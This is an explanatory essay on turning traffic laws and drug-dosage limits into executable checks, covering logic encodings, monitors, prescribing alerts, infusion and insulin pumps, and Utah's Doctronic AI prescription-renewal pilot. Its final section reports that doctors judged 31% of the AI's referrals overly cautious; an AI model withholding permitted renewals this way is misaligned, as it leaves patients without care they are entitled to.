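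A long premise is hard to maintain, because every new exception means editing the original formula. Defeasible Deontic Logic, a language for obligations and permissions that have exceptions, instead lets the encoder write each exception as a separate rule and rank it above the general one. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) illustrates this with Australian copyright law, where one rule forbids people who don't own the copyright to reproduce a work and another permits fair dealing for research. Without a ranking, the two rules conflict and the logic reaches no conclusion. Once the encoder ranks the permission higher, fair dealing for research is lawful. This is closer to how legislatures write exceptions, but the encoder has to find every pair of rules that can conflict.

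Ranking also helps when a driver can't obey every rule at once, for example when the only way around an obstacle is across a solid line. The law seldom ranks its rules, but Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks" that order them by importance, so that a car breaks the less important rule.

### Translating the safe-distance rule

Speed limits are easy to write as formal conditions because the law specifies a number. For following distance, Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation gives no number and instead requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can, as a rule, stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly.

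*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* divides the work into codification, which turns the sentence into a logical structure, and concretisation, which gives each term in that structure an exact meaning. To codify section 4(1), an encoder has to identify when the duty applies and what it demands. It applies when another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it demands a safe gap:

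always (a vehicle is ahead in the same lane → gap ≥ safe distance)

The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions without listing any. One obvious candidate is a car that cuts in from the next lane. As soon as it does, the driver behind is in breach without having done anything wrong. An encoder could exempt that driver for, say, three seconds, using an operator that looks backwards:

always ((a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not cut in at any point in the last 3 s) → gap ≥ safe distance)

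The three seconds are the encoder's own choice. The regulation doesn't mention them, and a court might allow more or less.

Concretising "safe distance" takes the same stopping-distance formula as the rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, but applied to two cars. The follower, with speed *v*₁, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*₁, needs *v*₁*t* + *v*₁²/(2*a*₁) metres. The leader, with speed *v*₂ and braking rate *a*₂, travels another *v*₂²/(2*a*₂) metres before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

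gap ≥ *v*₁*t* + *v*₁²/(2*a*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*a*₂)

Suppose the follower is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leader 25 m/s (90 km/h). The follower reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 15 m while reacting and 75 m while braking, and the leader covers about 39 m. The required gap is 15 + 75 − 39, or about 51 m. If the actual gap is 45 m, the robustness is −6 m.

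Even this inequality doesn't cover every case, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, it may hit the leader while both are still moving. For example, suppose a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, and a leader at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s². The inequality requires a gap of 21.25 m, but the follower closes 23.5 m on the leader before their speeds match. A gap of 22 m would therefore satisfy the encoding, but the cars would collide. The encoding needs a second formula for such cases.

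Sensors can measure the two speeds and the gap. The reaction time and the two braking rates must come from elsewhere, because the regulation gives no figures for them, only the word "suddenly". *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists drivers' handbooks, physical models of braking and recordings of real traffic as the usual sources. One widely used physical model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. It assumes that the follower may still be speeding up during the reaction time and will then brake only gently. In this model, Yu and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.458 seconds and braking rates of about 2.1 m/s² for the follower and 7.6 m/s² for the leader.

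| Assumptions, for speeds of 30 and 25 m/s | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Reaction 0.5 s, follower brakes at 6 m/s², leader at 8 m/s² | 51 m |
| The same, but with a reaction time of 1 s | 66 m |
| The same as the first row, but the follower also brakes at 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with the values of Yu and colleagues | 198 m |

All four rows encode the same sentence of the regulation, yet the largest gap is about six times the smallest. The cautious figure may suit a car planning its own driving, since a longer gap has little downside there, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of an offence. Yu and colleagues point out that it is hard to blame drivers for ignoring such a model when no accident has happened, and most of the vehicles they recorded changing lanes did not leave that much room.

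### Numbers from observed driving

Researchers built a monitor, a program that runs in a vehicle and reports breaches of traffic law without controlling the steering or brakes. Each legal article becomes a formula in metric temporal logic with a trigger and a judgement, so that the monitor checks the rule about lane lines, for example, only while the vehicle is touching one. They tested six articles of the Chinese traffic regulations. Three of these use words that no sensor can measure, so the researchers replaced the words with numbers taken from the way people drive.

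One of these articles forbids driving on the line between two lanes. Read literally, it would forbid changing lanes. Yu and colleagues timed 1,753 complete lane changes in drone recordings of congested Chinese highways. In 99% of them, the vehicle was off the line within six seconds, so the monitor reports a breach only when a vehicle stays on the line longer than that.

The other two articles say that a driver changing lanes may not "impede" other vehicles, and that a turning vehicle may not "interfere" with one going straight. The researchers defined these words using two principles. The first is that there should be no crash, which they assessed with measures such as the time to collision. The second is that there should be no change, meaning that the other driver shouldn't have to react. They counted a following driver as having reacted if the car braked harder than 0.7 m/s² or drifted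 unusually far from the middle of its lane. They took the 0.7 m/s² threshold from a United Nations braking regulation, where it determines when brake lights should stay off.

| Wording of the article | Number in the monitor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not drive on the dividing line | At most 6 s on the line | 1,753 lane changes |
| Not impede the vehicle ahead when changing lanes | At least 1.8 s to collision | 1,015 lane changes behind a slower vehicle |
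| Not impede the vehicle behind in the new lane | A gap of 13.6 m at equal speeds, more if the vehicle behind is faster, up to 50 m | 767 lane changes |
| Not interfere with traffic going straight when turning | At least 3.4 s between the two vehicles' arrival at the crossing point | 341 left turns ahead of oncoming traffic |

No number separates the cases cleanly, because some drivers brake for a car that is far away and others don't react to one that is very close. Each threshold therefore trades false alarms against missed breaches. For the gap to the vehicle behind, the researchers chose a false-alarm rate of 24%, with 160 lane changes wrongly flagged and 8 breaches missed. For left turns they chose 6%, with 9 wrongly flagged and 42 missed. They say a monitor for government use should seldom accuse drivers who have complied. The left-turn threshold fits that aim much better than the lane-change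 one.

When they ran the finished monitor on the recordings, the precise articles produced the strangest results. The monitor flagged 95% of the highway vehicles it checked for speed and 84% of those it checked for following distance. The regulations set a minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway and a minimum gap of 50 m at speeds below 100 km/h, but the roads were so congested that hardly anyone could comply. The formula has no exception for traffic jams, although a police officer would not ticket everyone in one. By contrast, only 4% of the vehicles that touched a lane line stayed on it too long, as expected, because the researchers chose the six-second limit to fit what these same drivers did.

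The distance formula also contains a small error. The article prohibits gaps of less than 50 m, so exactly 50 m is allowed, but the formula requires more than 50 m. This makes no practical difference on a motorway, but in a dosing program the same error would reject a prescription for exactly the maximum dose.

Fitting thresholds to behaviour makes sense for enforcement, because a penalty that falls on most drivers will look arbitrary. It is weaker as an interpretation of the law, because it measures only what is normal. If drivers in a city habitually cut in closely and others have learned not to react, the fitted threshold will permit cutting in closely. A court deciding whether one driver impeded another wouldn't treat the majority's habits as conclusive. Yu and colleagues accept that government agencies and other interested parties should help set the final thresholds.

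A test on a self-driving truck showed that the monitor is practical. The researchers staged three breaches on a test road, and the monitor reported all of them. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds.

Later work covers more of the law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the earlier monitor, object that experts have to write logical formulas by hand and rewrite them whenever the law changes. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and had a language model work out which ones apply in a given traffic situation and what they require. They built a monitor on this basis and used it at a national competition, where 20 self-driving systems drove through 15 difficult scenarios on real roads with simulated traffic. The monitor found that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings and that more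 than half failed to give way properly to vehicles or pedestrians with priority. Experts confirmed the reported breaches. However, the new approach mostly just shifts the translation from experts to a language model. Its output is a list of things a car must or must not do, and a vague provision still needs a number before a monitor can test it.

### How reliably people translate

Programmers and lawyers have been turning legislation into software for decades, but few researchers have observed them doing it. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded 15 teams turning part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises people in debt. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. The teams had up to five hours and could use the internet.

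The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from certain kinds of fraud, child support and similar obligations, and education debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". "Undue hardship" is vague, but the structure is clear. Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so a program should give advice on every kind of debt the user has.

Only two of the 15 programs did so. Some stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan never learned that it might be forgiven. Several teams thought the text allowed fraudsters to escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text said. The computer scientists generally found the task easy and spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students. None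 of the participants recognised the errors in their programs.

One of the two correct programs came from a team with a law student and the other from a team without. The experiment had too few teams to show that legal expertise makes no difference, but it does show how that expertise can fail to reach the code. The law students usually understood the statute and explained it correctly, but their flowcharts or outlines didn't say what should happen to a person with several debts, and their partners implemented them literally. In the successful mixed team, the law student kept asking how the code worked and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

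The vague phrase "undue hardship" caused a different problem. Six of the nine teams of computer scientists asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, the very question they needed answered. Two took a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. The law students knew that courts have developed tests for the phrase, but five of the six mixed teams made those tests stricter so that a program could apply them. For example, many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which is a clear number but a stricter test, since courts have forgiven the loans of people with incomes above it.

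The participants were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. The structural error should still worry anyone who encodes traffic law, where several provisions often apply at once. A program that stops at the first provision it finds, such as the one for a green light, may not check whether a pedestrian is still on the crossing.

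Two translators can also encode the same law differently without either being wrong. In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained coders separately turned the same sections of the Copyright Act into Defeasible Deontic Logic. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* reports that, on average, only 4% of the basic statements they defined matched, and none of their rules did. In the second week, the coders agreed on a list of basic statements before separately encoding other sections. The overlap rose to 58% for statements but only 1% for rules.

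Much of this disagreement was about names. After the researchers removed differences in naming and grammar, the rules overlapped by 17% in the first week and 39% in the second. Some of the remaining differences affected the meaning. One coder treated the Act's exception for "research or study" as a single condition, and another treated it as two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single condition could give the wrong answer.

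The newer study used a fixed procedure to try to improve agreement between coders. Coders first pick out subjects, actions and objects, then obligations and permissions, and then the "if … then" structure. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka applied it to mostly the same sections. When the research team monitored them, 87% of the two groups' rules matched, or about 97% after the researchers paired rules that meant the same thing. When the groups worked on their own, the figures were 18% and 38%. The two conditions used different sections of the Act, but the drop is so large that the supervision probably explains much of the agreement. Neither experiment measured whether the encodings were correct, and coders can agree on an incorrect encoding.

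### How reliably language models translate

A language model can produce a formula in seconds, so the practical question is how much checking the formula needs. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. The model had to translate an English version of each rule into Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules.

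The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model saw 19 examples of rules in ordinary English with their translations. The second was the same, except that the rules were in simplified, more regular English. The third used no examples and took the model through four stages: identifying who does what and under which conditions, describing the traffic scene, including facts implicit in the rule, converting this into logic, and putting the result in a standard format. The researchers then judged by hand whether each translation ran and meant the same as the original.

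| Method | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages | 15 |
| Examples in ordinary English | 12 |
| Examples in simplified English | 11 |

The four-stage method got four rules right that the examples in ordinary English got wrong, and it got one wrong that they got right. The result is encouraging, but 20 rules about a single marking are too few to establish how much better the method is.

The kinds of errors are more informative than the totals. In a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, one method wrote "and" instead of "or", changing which lanes the rule applies to. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Their translations lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. The methods also had trouble with rules that involve time, because Prolog has no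 built-in operators like "until". "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. Where a rule required a safe distance, the model created a condition called "safe distance" but didn't give it a number.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or". Using temporal logic instead of Prolog would handle "until". Even a better model couldn't find the number that is missing from the text, though it could suggest one and explain where it came from.

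Jian and colleagues tested a different step, finding the provisions that apply. They classified traffic situations into 227 categories, from T-junctions to fog, and trained short add-ons that helped a small open model, Qwen3-8B, match each provision to the right categories. Without the add-ons, the model found 96% of the categories that applied, but only about 19% of the categories it assigned were right. For instance, it assigned provisions that mentioned traffic lights to junctions, even if they didn't mention junctions. With the add-ons, it found 95% of the categories that applied, and 76% of those it assigned were right.

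The researchers then had the model generate requirements for what a car must and must not do in 896 distinct combinations of road features, which they had extracted from 5,897 recorded scenarios. They scored its answers by word overlap with human-written requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method scored 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternative.

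The improvement is large, but shared words are a rough measure of legal accuracy. An answer that gives a minimum gap of 5 m instead of 50 m has only one wrong word. These scores don't measure how often a car that followed the model's answers would break the law.

A better way to check an encoding, whether a person or a model wrote it, is to run it on test cases. A lawyer can describe short sequences of driving and say which ones are lawful, such as a fire engine driving at 52 on an emergency call, a car driving at 52 just after leaving the zone, and a driver whose safe gap disappears when another car cuts in. If the formula gives a different answer, someone has made a mistake. The faulty bankruptcy programs would have failed a test with a debtor who owed both child support and a student loan. Every team in that experiment tested its program, but in half of the mixed teams the law student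 took no part in the testing.

Test cases work only where the lawyer knows the answer. Nobody can tell from section 4(1) alone whether a gap of 45 m at 108 km/h is lawful, so a test can't show whether an engineer chose the right braking rate. Until a court or a regulator settles the rate, the engineers can only record which rate they used and why.

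## Writing dosage limits as executable checks

Unlike a safe following distance, a maximum dose is usually stated in numbers, but there are often several, and a dose has to stay within all of them. One drug may have a maximum per dose, a maximum per day and a minimum interval between doses. Doctors often calculate doses from body weight, up to a fixed cap. Poor kidney function or a second drug may lower the maximums or lengthen the interval.

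### Several maximums for one drug

Many children's hospitals limit a single dose of paracetamol to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and never more than 1,000 mg. For a patient who weighs *w* kilograms, the maximum is the smaller of the two figures:

single dose ≤ min(15*w*, 1,000) mg

A 20 kg child may therefore have up to 300 mg. For an 80 kg patient, the weight-based limit is 1,200 mg, so the 1,000 mg cap applies.

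The FDA's label for injected acetaminophen combines the same two numbers differently. The maximum single dose is 15 mg/kg for patients under 50 kg and 1,000 mg for patients who weigh 50 kg or more.

| Body weight | 15 mg/kg, capped at 1,000 mg | FDA label for the injection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 300 mg | 300 mg |
| 49 kg | 735 mg | 735 mg |
| 50 kg | 750 mg | 1,000 mg |
| 60 kg | 900 mg | 1,000 mg |
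| 80 kg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |

The two encodings differ by up to 250 mg for patients between 50 and 67 kg. A programmer who enforces the label using the other document's formula will block doses that the label allows. The label's maximum also jumps by a third at 50 kg, so a small error in a patient's weight matters much more there than at 30 kg or 80 kg.

The program also has to apply the rolling 24-hour total. For a 20 kg child the label's daily maximum is 1,500 mg, and six doses of 300 mg at the minimum four-hour interval would come to 1,800 mg. Once four hours have passed since the last dose, the limit on the next one is:

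next dose ≤ min(single-dose maximum, daily maximum − total over the preceding 24 hours)

Suppose the child gets 300 mg every four hours, starting at 6:00.

| Time | Total over the preceding 24 hours | Largest dose allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 0 mg | 300 mg |
| 10:00 | 300 mg | 300 mg |
| 14:00 | 600 mg | 300 mg |
| 18:00 | 900 mg | 300 mg |
| 22:00 | 1,200 mg | 300 mg |
| 2:00 | 1,500 mg | None |
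| 6:00 | 1,200 mg | 300 mg |

Running the check before each dose is enough, because only another dose can raise the total. The last row is correct only if a dose given exactly 24 hours earlier no longer counts. If the programmer writes "24 hours or less" instead of "less than 24 hours", the program will reject the 6:00 dose and the nurse will have to wait until 6:01.

Two prescriptions can also exceed the daily maximum together. Suppose a doctor prescribes an adult 650 mg of acetaminophen every four hours as needed, or up to 3,900 mg a day. A second doctor prescribes up to six headache tablets a day, each containing 325 mg of acetaminophen, which adds up to 1,950 mg. Each prescription is within the 4,000 mg maximum, but together they allow 5,850 mg.

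Other adjustments depend on facts about the patient that change over time. Apixaban is a blood thinner, and its US label recommends 5 mg twice a day for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which suggests weak kidneys. A 79-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has healthy kidneys meets one condition. On their 80th birthday they meet two, and the recommended dose halves. This reduction doesn't apply when apixaban treats a clot in the leg or lung, so the program must also check the diagnosis.

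Adding a second drug can put an existing dose over its limit. The US label for simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, sets a maximum of 20 mg a day for patients who also take the blood-pressure drug amlodipine. Someone who has taken 40 mg a day for years exceeds that limit when another doctor prescribes amlodipine, even though the simvastatin prescription hasn't changed. A program that checks a dose only when a doctor first orders it would miss this.

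### Languages for sharing the checks

Hospitals need many of the same checks, so informatics researchers have designed languages for writing checks that other institutions can reuse. Arden Syntax, the oldest in wide use, grew out of a 1989 meeting of its designers. HL7, an organisation that publishes technical standards for health data, now maintains it. Each module in an Arden program handles one decision. For a paracetamol check, the module would state what triggers it (a new order), which data it needs (dose and weight), the logic (whether the dose is above the maximum) and the action (a warning).

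Hospitals can share a module's logic but often not its database queries, because they store data such as a patient's weight in different places and formats. Arden's designers therefore let each hospital write its own queries between curly braces. Anyone who imports a module has to rewrite those queries. Specialists call this the "curly braces problem".

Clinical Quality Language (CQL), another HL7 language, deals with much of this by working with FHIR, a common format for health records. It also has units built in, so it can compare 0.5 g with 400 mg correctly. But its treatment of missing data can catch authors out. Consider this simplified check:

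if ordered dose > 15 mg/kg × weight, then warn; otherwise accept

If nobody has recorded the patient's weight, CQL evaluates the comparison as "null", meaning unknown. An "if" statement in CQL treats null as false, so the program accepts the order. The author has to test for a missing weight first and choose a response, such as refusing to continue until someone weighs the patient.

The World Health Organization's SMART Guidelines are a publishing method rather than a language. The WHO splits each guideline into five layers. The first is the ordinary text, and the second restates it as workflows, data lists and decision tables that doctors and programmers can both read. The third encodes this in FHIR and CQL, the fourth is working software, and the fifth is for methods that adapt to data. Countries are supposed to adapt the content to their own policies, medicines and clinics before they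 build anything, so two countries can end up with different thresholds from the same WHO guideline.

None of the three determines what happens when a dose is too high. An author can write "warn" or "block" in any of them, and a hospital can change one to the other. Hospital committees of pharmacists and doctors make many of these choices.

### Dose checks in electronic prescribing

Most hospital prescribing software uses tables and rules rather than a learned model. When a doctor enters a drug, dose, route and frequency, the software converts the dose to a standard unit and calculates the daily total. It then fetches the patient's age, weight and kidney test results, if the record contains them, and looks up the maximum dose for that drug and kind of patient, usually in a database the hospital licenses from a commercial supplier. If the dose is above the maximum, the doctor normally sees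 a warning and can continue after giving a reason.

Doctors override alerts very often. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Because that share varies so widely, an override rate by itself is weak evidence of whether a check is useful. Someone also has to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of alert.

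*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers about 157,000 alerts at a large American academic centre. Clinicians overrode 53% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides in their sample appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77% of the allergy alerts and 78% of the kidney-function alerts, even though the kidney alerts were mostly right. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Many allergy alerts are false alarms, since records often list an old stomach upset as an allergy.

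Inappropriate overrides may harm patients. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, and the patient's condition could have influenced how reviewers judged an override, so the sixfold difference may overstate the effect.

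Override studies also count only the alerts that appeared. To find out what the software misses, researchers have to test it with dangerous orders. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) used a test in which hospitals entered orders for simulated patients, many of them modelled on orders that had injured or killed real people. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, but hospitals scored only 46% in 2018 on advanced checks, which combine an order with facts such as laboratory results or diagnoses. Hospitals have had years to improve since then, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, because comparing a dose with a fixed maximum takes one lookup, while adjusting the maximum for the patient requires data that the software may not have connected to the order.

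### What drug libraries catch

An infusion pump applies its drug library later, when a nurse selects the drug and concentration and enters the patient's weight and the dose. The pump then converts the dose into a flow rate.

Suppose a 70 kg patient needs noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That is 7 micrograms a minute, or 420 an hour. If the bag contains 16 micrograms per millilitre, the pump has to deliver about 26 ml an hour. Now suppose the nurse enters the weight as 154, which is the right figure in pounds. The dose on the screen is still 0.1, well within the usual limits, but the pump delivers 58 ml an hour, more than twice the intended amount. A per-kilogram limit can't catch a wrong weight, so the hospital would also need a limit on the weight or on the total flow.

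Pump records contain many cases where a hard limit stopped a dose that was many times too high, as in the neonatal study and the data of Souza and colleagues. Evidence that patients come to less harm overall is much weaker. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) ran one of the few controlled tests, *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*, switching the pumps' warnings on and off in alternating periods for 744 admissions of heart surgery patients. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 days of pump use with the warnings on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that chance could explain. Nurses bypassed the drug library in a quarter of infusions while the warnings were on, so the trial mostly showed that a check people can easily avoid does little. In the newer records, about 4% of infusions were outside the library,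 which suggests that hospitals have got better at preventing this.

Even with higher compliance, errors that no dose limit covers will remain. In *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017), Schnock, Dykes and colleagues report at least one error in 60% of the 1,164 infusions they observed in ten American hospitals, although only 0.4% of infusions involved an error that could have harmed the patient. Many of the errors were breaches of hospital policy, such as incomplete labels. A pump can't check whether the doctor ordered the drug, whether the bag contains the drug the nurse selected, or whether it is connected to the right patient. It also accepts any wrong dose within the permitted range.

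### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

In automated insulin delivery, software chooses doses without a nurse or doctor approving each one. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, a controller calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The limits have to prevent both overdoses and underdoses, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and too little for too long causes ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

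Tandem's Control-IQ combines adaptive and fixed parts. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a mathematical model and adjusts the background flow of insulin accordingly.

| Part of Control-IQ | Setting | Adapts to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal background rate, and how far one unit lowers glucose | Chosen by the patient and clinician | Yes |
| Actual background rate | Recalculated every five minutes | Yes |
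| Usual target range for predicted glucose | 112.5–160 mg/dL | No |
| Suspension of the background flow | When predicted glucose is below 70 mg/dL | No |
| Automatic correction dose | When predicted glucose is above 180 mg/dL, at most once an hour | No |
| Size of that correction | 60% of the calculated amount, up to 6 units | The calculation does, but the 60% and the cap don't |

Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the controller predicts 210. Reaching the correction target of 110 would take 2.5 units, so the controller gives 60% of that, or 1.5 units. For a patient who needs a unit for every 10 mg/dL, the full correction would be 10 units, so the controller gives 6. If the prediction is any higher, the cap keeps that patient's dose at 6 units. The cap applies only to automatic doses, and a patient can still request a larger dose with a meal.

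Other systems, such as Insulet's Omnipod 5, adapt more. Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of the patient's daily insulin need each time they attach a new pump, roughly every three days, but it still pauses delivery whenever the sensor reads below 60 mg/dL. Both products adapt to the patient only within fixed limits. Both also depend on the sensor. If it reads 100 mg/dL when the true level is 60, the condition for pausing isn't met.

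The FDA's regulation on such controllers dates from its authorisation of Control-IQ in December 2019 and sets no maximum dose. Instead, the manufacturer must show with clinical data that the controller works in its intended users, and show in a separate study that they can use it safely. The manufacturer must also specify how accurate a connected sensor and pump have to be, trace every identified hazard to a control, and show that the control works in the final design. Therapy must stay safe when the devices lose contact with each other. Control-IQ, for example, returns to the patient's preset background rate after about 20 minutes without a sensor reading. The controller must also record its commands, malfunctions and alarms. Tandem therefore chose the figure of 6 units itself, and the FDA judged it as part of the whole design.

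The whole design has done well in randomised trials. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. Nobody had severe low blood sugar, and one person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version in 319 people over 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the controller and from 51% to 52% without it. These results are much stronger than anything available for dose alerts or drug libraries, but they measure the combined effect of the controller and its limits, because no trial included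 a group using the controller without the cap.

### AI systems that renew prescriptions

An insulin controller adjusts one drug using a measurement that arrives every five minutes. Since January 2026, the AI service Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for many drugs in Utah, relying mostly on what patients tell it. Utah lets selected companies test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. The conditions for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

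Doctronic may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, such as a strong opioid. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and drug combinations, each with one or two medical conditions. The list includes amlodipine for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, albuterol for asthma, sertraline for depression and several contraceptives. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs, according to co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since removed several drugs over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That was probably flecainide, the only drug the original list gives for "arrhythmia".

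A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and compares them with a national prescription database. If the database contains a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI, and both they and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

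The list of drugs clearly encodes scope but contains no doses, so each patient's maximum dose is in effect whatever the last doctor prescribed. This protects against an AI that invents a dose, and it works well as long as the patient's circumstances haven't changed. It doesn't protect the apixaban patient who has just turned 80, or the simvastatin patient whose other doctor has added amlodipine. All three drugs are on the original list, as are plain acetaminophen and the headache tablet that contains it. Doctronic says it checks for interactions on every renewal, which could catch the amlodipine and the duplicated acetaminophen if the AI knows about both prescriptions.

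Kidney function is harder to check, because patients seldom know their creatinine. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians pointed out that a renewal may require laboratory monitoring and can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. In August, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public documents still didn't show that the AI could see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Without the creatinine value, an AI could apply the apixaban rule correctly and still get this patient's dose wrong.

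According to the agreement, doctors check the renewals in three phases. A doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic reports that the 250 and 1,000 limits apply separately to each group of medicines, which would explain why the first phase has lasted so long. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

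The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state kept it running and, in its reply, cited the doctor's review of every renewal in the first phase (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

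Results from the first five months come from Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic publicly cites this figure as agreement with doctors, but it counts split decisions as agreement. The doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing a blood test that was missing from it.

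The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the referral threshold is the pilot's main safeguard once routine review ends. These figures measure only how often that threshold is too strict.

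About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards, which include a hard block on controlled substances, made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarised. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two figures may count different things, since some patients presumably gave up before the AI reached a recommendation. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing renewals for the state. They have flagged 13 over safety concerns,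 and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals they reviewed, though 13 would be a lot if they came from fewer than 600.

In August the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, and in November patients could still use the service, for $4 a renewal. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 more. The parties signed it in October 2025, but the medical board dates it to 6 January 2026, so the first term has either just ended or is about to. The FDA told reporters in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

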